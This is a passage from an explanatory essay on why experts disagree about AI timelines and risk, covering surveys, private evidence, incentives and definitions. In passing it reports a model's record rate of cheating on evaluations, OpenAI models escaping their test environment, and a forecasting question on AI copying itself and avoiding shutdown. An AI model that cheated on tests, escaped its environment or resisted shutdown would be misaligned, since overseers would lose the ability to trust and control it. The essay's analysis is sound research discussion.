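Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2024, models could hardly solve any problems from a high school competition. In autumn 2026, an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord was more cautious about the same results, writing that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need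 it even less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want understanding, and a long list of proofs may not give them much of it, but a company mostly wants to know which training method produces a better model. A system that can keep combining known ideas would therefore be very valuable to a company.

Patel cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a discovery of this kind. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it about two years earlier because the main ideas were already available. The example is encouraging, but it was identified in hindsight, and nobody knows how many more discoveries of that size existing ideas can produce. Checking a proof also takes few resources, while checking a new training method can require a large experiment. Erdil takes the resources needed for such experiments seriously as a bottleneck, and success in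 mathematics is little evidence about that bottleneck.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel answers a reader who objected that he could not have a "real job" using AI every day, because people who did were seeing nothing like what he described. Patel accepts much of this complaint. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job, and he thinks it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. But someone can believe without contradiction that AI is a mediocre office assistant and will soon be an excellent AI researcher, so daily experience with AI in the office isn't enough to determine how soon it will be good at research.

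### Private evidence and the choice of experts

People inside AI companies see unreleased models and internal results. Patel cites Anthropic's report that, as of August, Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Outsiders have to guess whether "leads" means choosing the question or just carrying out most of the steps, while employees can watch the work being done.

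Naam's argument shows how missing evidence can leave a dispute open. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has published less detail than OpenAI. Naam also calls Anthropic's redactions from METR's study irresponsible. One reply Naam considers is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic could do much to settle this by publishing comparable figures.

Outside testers see more, but often with conditions attached. METR discloses that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. These terms did not stop METR from reporting the model's record rate of cheating, but readers can't know what else a tester might have written. More access would not by itself produce agreement, since METR and Anthropic had trouble interpreting evidence they had both seen.

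The answer also depends on who is asked. In the April and May survey described earlier, the median dates that superforecasters, experts and the public gave for an eight-hour horizon spanned nine years. A newspaper could honestly report any of these dates as what "forecasters" or "people" expect. Surveying only experts doesn't solve the problem, because people choose their fields partly based on what they already believe. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous soon has more reason to work on AI safety than someone who considers the idea silly. A survey of AI safety researchers will therefore tend to find concern, however carefully they have thought about it.

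### What happened when forecasters argued it out

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on the question. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. Both groups read the other side's arguments, discussed them for weeks and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

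The concerned group ended with a median estimate of 20%, and the sceptics with 0.12%. Neither had moved much towards the other. One of the questions most likely to reduce the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

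This effect is surprisingly small for such a dramatic ability, which suggests that most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction or a major fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. A large part of their dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected AI to develop and spread more slowly, giving people more time to respond.

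The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the two medians don't represent experts or superforecasters in general. The study also took place before most of the progress that changed Patel's mind, so the same sceptics might answer differently now.

Question wording alone can produce a large gap between forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

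An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date researchers forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps "occupation" made them think of nurses and judges, while "task" made them think of puzzles and programs. The same population of researchers can seem to expect advanced AI soon or much later depending on one word in the question. A 20-year difference between two surveys is therefore poor evidence that their respondents disagree, unless both surveys used the same question.

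### Incentives to sound alarmed or calm

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) compares METR's chart to a Rorschach test because people interpret it so differently. Enthusiasts see evidence that human-level AI is near, worriers see a catastrophe, and chief executives see departments they may be able to replace. Some of them also stand to gain from their interpretation.

AI companies can profit from alarm, since a dangerous-sounding model is good advertising. Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender (2026), in an opinion article for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, accuse companies of showing off hacking skills and mathematical breakthroughs that look less impressive on inspection. They blame the hacking incidents on poor security, and argue that calling a model "runaway" lets a company shift responsibility for its own failures onto its product. Their point about responsibility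 is a good one, because OpenAI built and ran the test environment its models escaped from. Their doubts about the mathematics look much less justified now, a few months later.

A company can also benefit from playing down a model's dangers, because admitting that the model has crossed a threshold can be costly. It may therefore stress the model's power in an advertisement and its limits in a safety report. Safety organisations have incentives too, since they raise money more easily when danger seems close, and writers on both sides gain readers from striking conclusions.

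Forecasters' incentives don't show whose forecast is right. A company with a strong incentive to exaggerate may still have built what it describes, as OpenAI's confirmed exploits show. But because of these incentives, evidence that someone published against their own interest deserves more weight, as do results that outsiders can check.

### Would better definitions end the dispute?

In the invented example, agreeing on what "dangerous" means would greatly narrow the range of predicted dates. With both the definition and the trend open, the dates range from 5 to 49 months away, a spread of about 44 months. If everyone agreed on 167-hour tasks, the spread would fall to 10 months. If they agreed on 2,000-hour tasks, it would still be 21 months, because the two trends have longer to diverge, so a shared definition helps most when the capability is expected soon.

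A precise definition would also prevent differences caused only by wording, like the one between tasks and occupations. It could reduce disagreement about test scores if it specified a real result, such as an intrusion into a defended network, instead of a score. But a definition that is easy to check is usually narrow. Everyone might agree that a model had passed 40 hours on METR's tasks and still disagree about whether that made it dangerous. They would then be arguing about how much the score matters instead of when the model reached it, and defining the score more exactly could not settle that.

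The remaining causes of disagreement would persist even if experts agreed on a perfect definition. Erdil and Kokotajlo answered the same question with the same deadline, and their answers differed by at least 30 percentage points. The concerned and sceptical forecasters of 2023 also shared a definition, but their final estimates differed by more than a factor of 100. With agreed terms, experts would still not know whether the recent trend will last, outsiders would still lack access to private results, and companies would still care about their share price.

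Experiments could narrow the disagreement about bottlenecks. A company could hold its computing power fixed, vary how much AI labour a research team may use, and measure how much faster the team improves a model. The result would support Kokotajlo's view if progress kept speeding up as the AI improved, and Erdil's if the gains soon faded. Only the leading companies have the chips and models to run that experiment at full scale, and they would decide how much of the result to publish.
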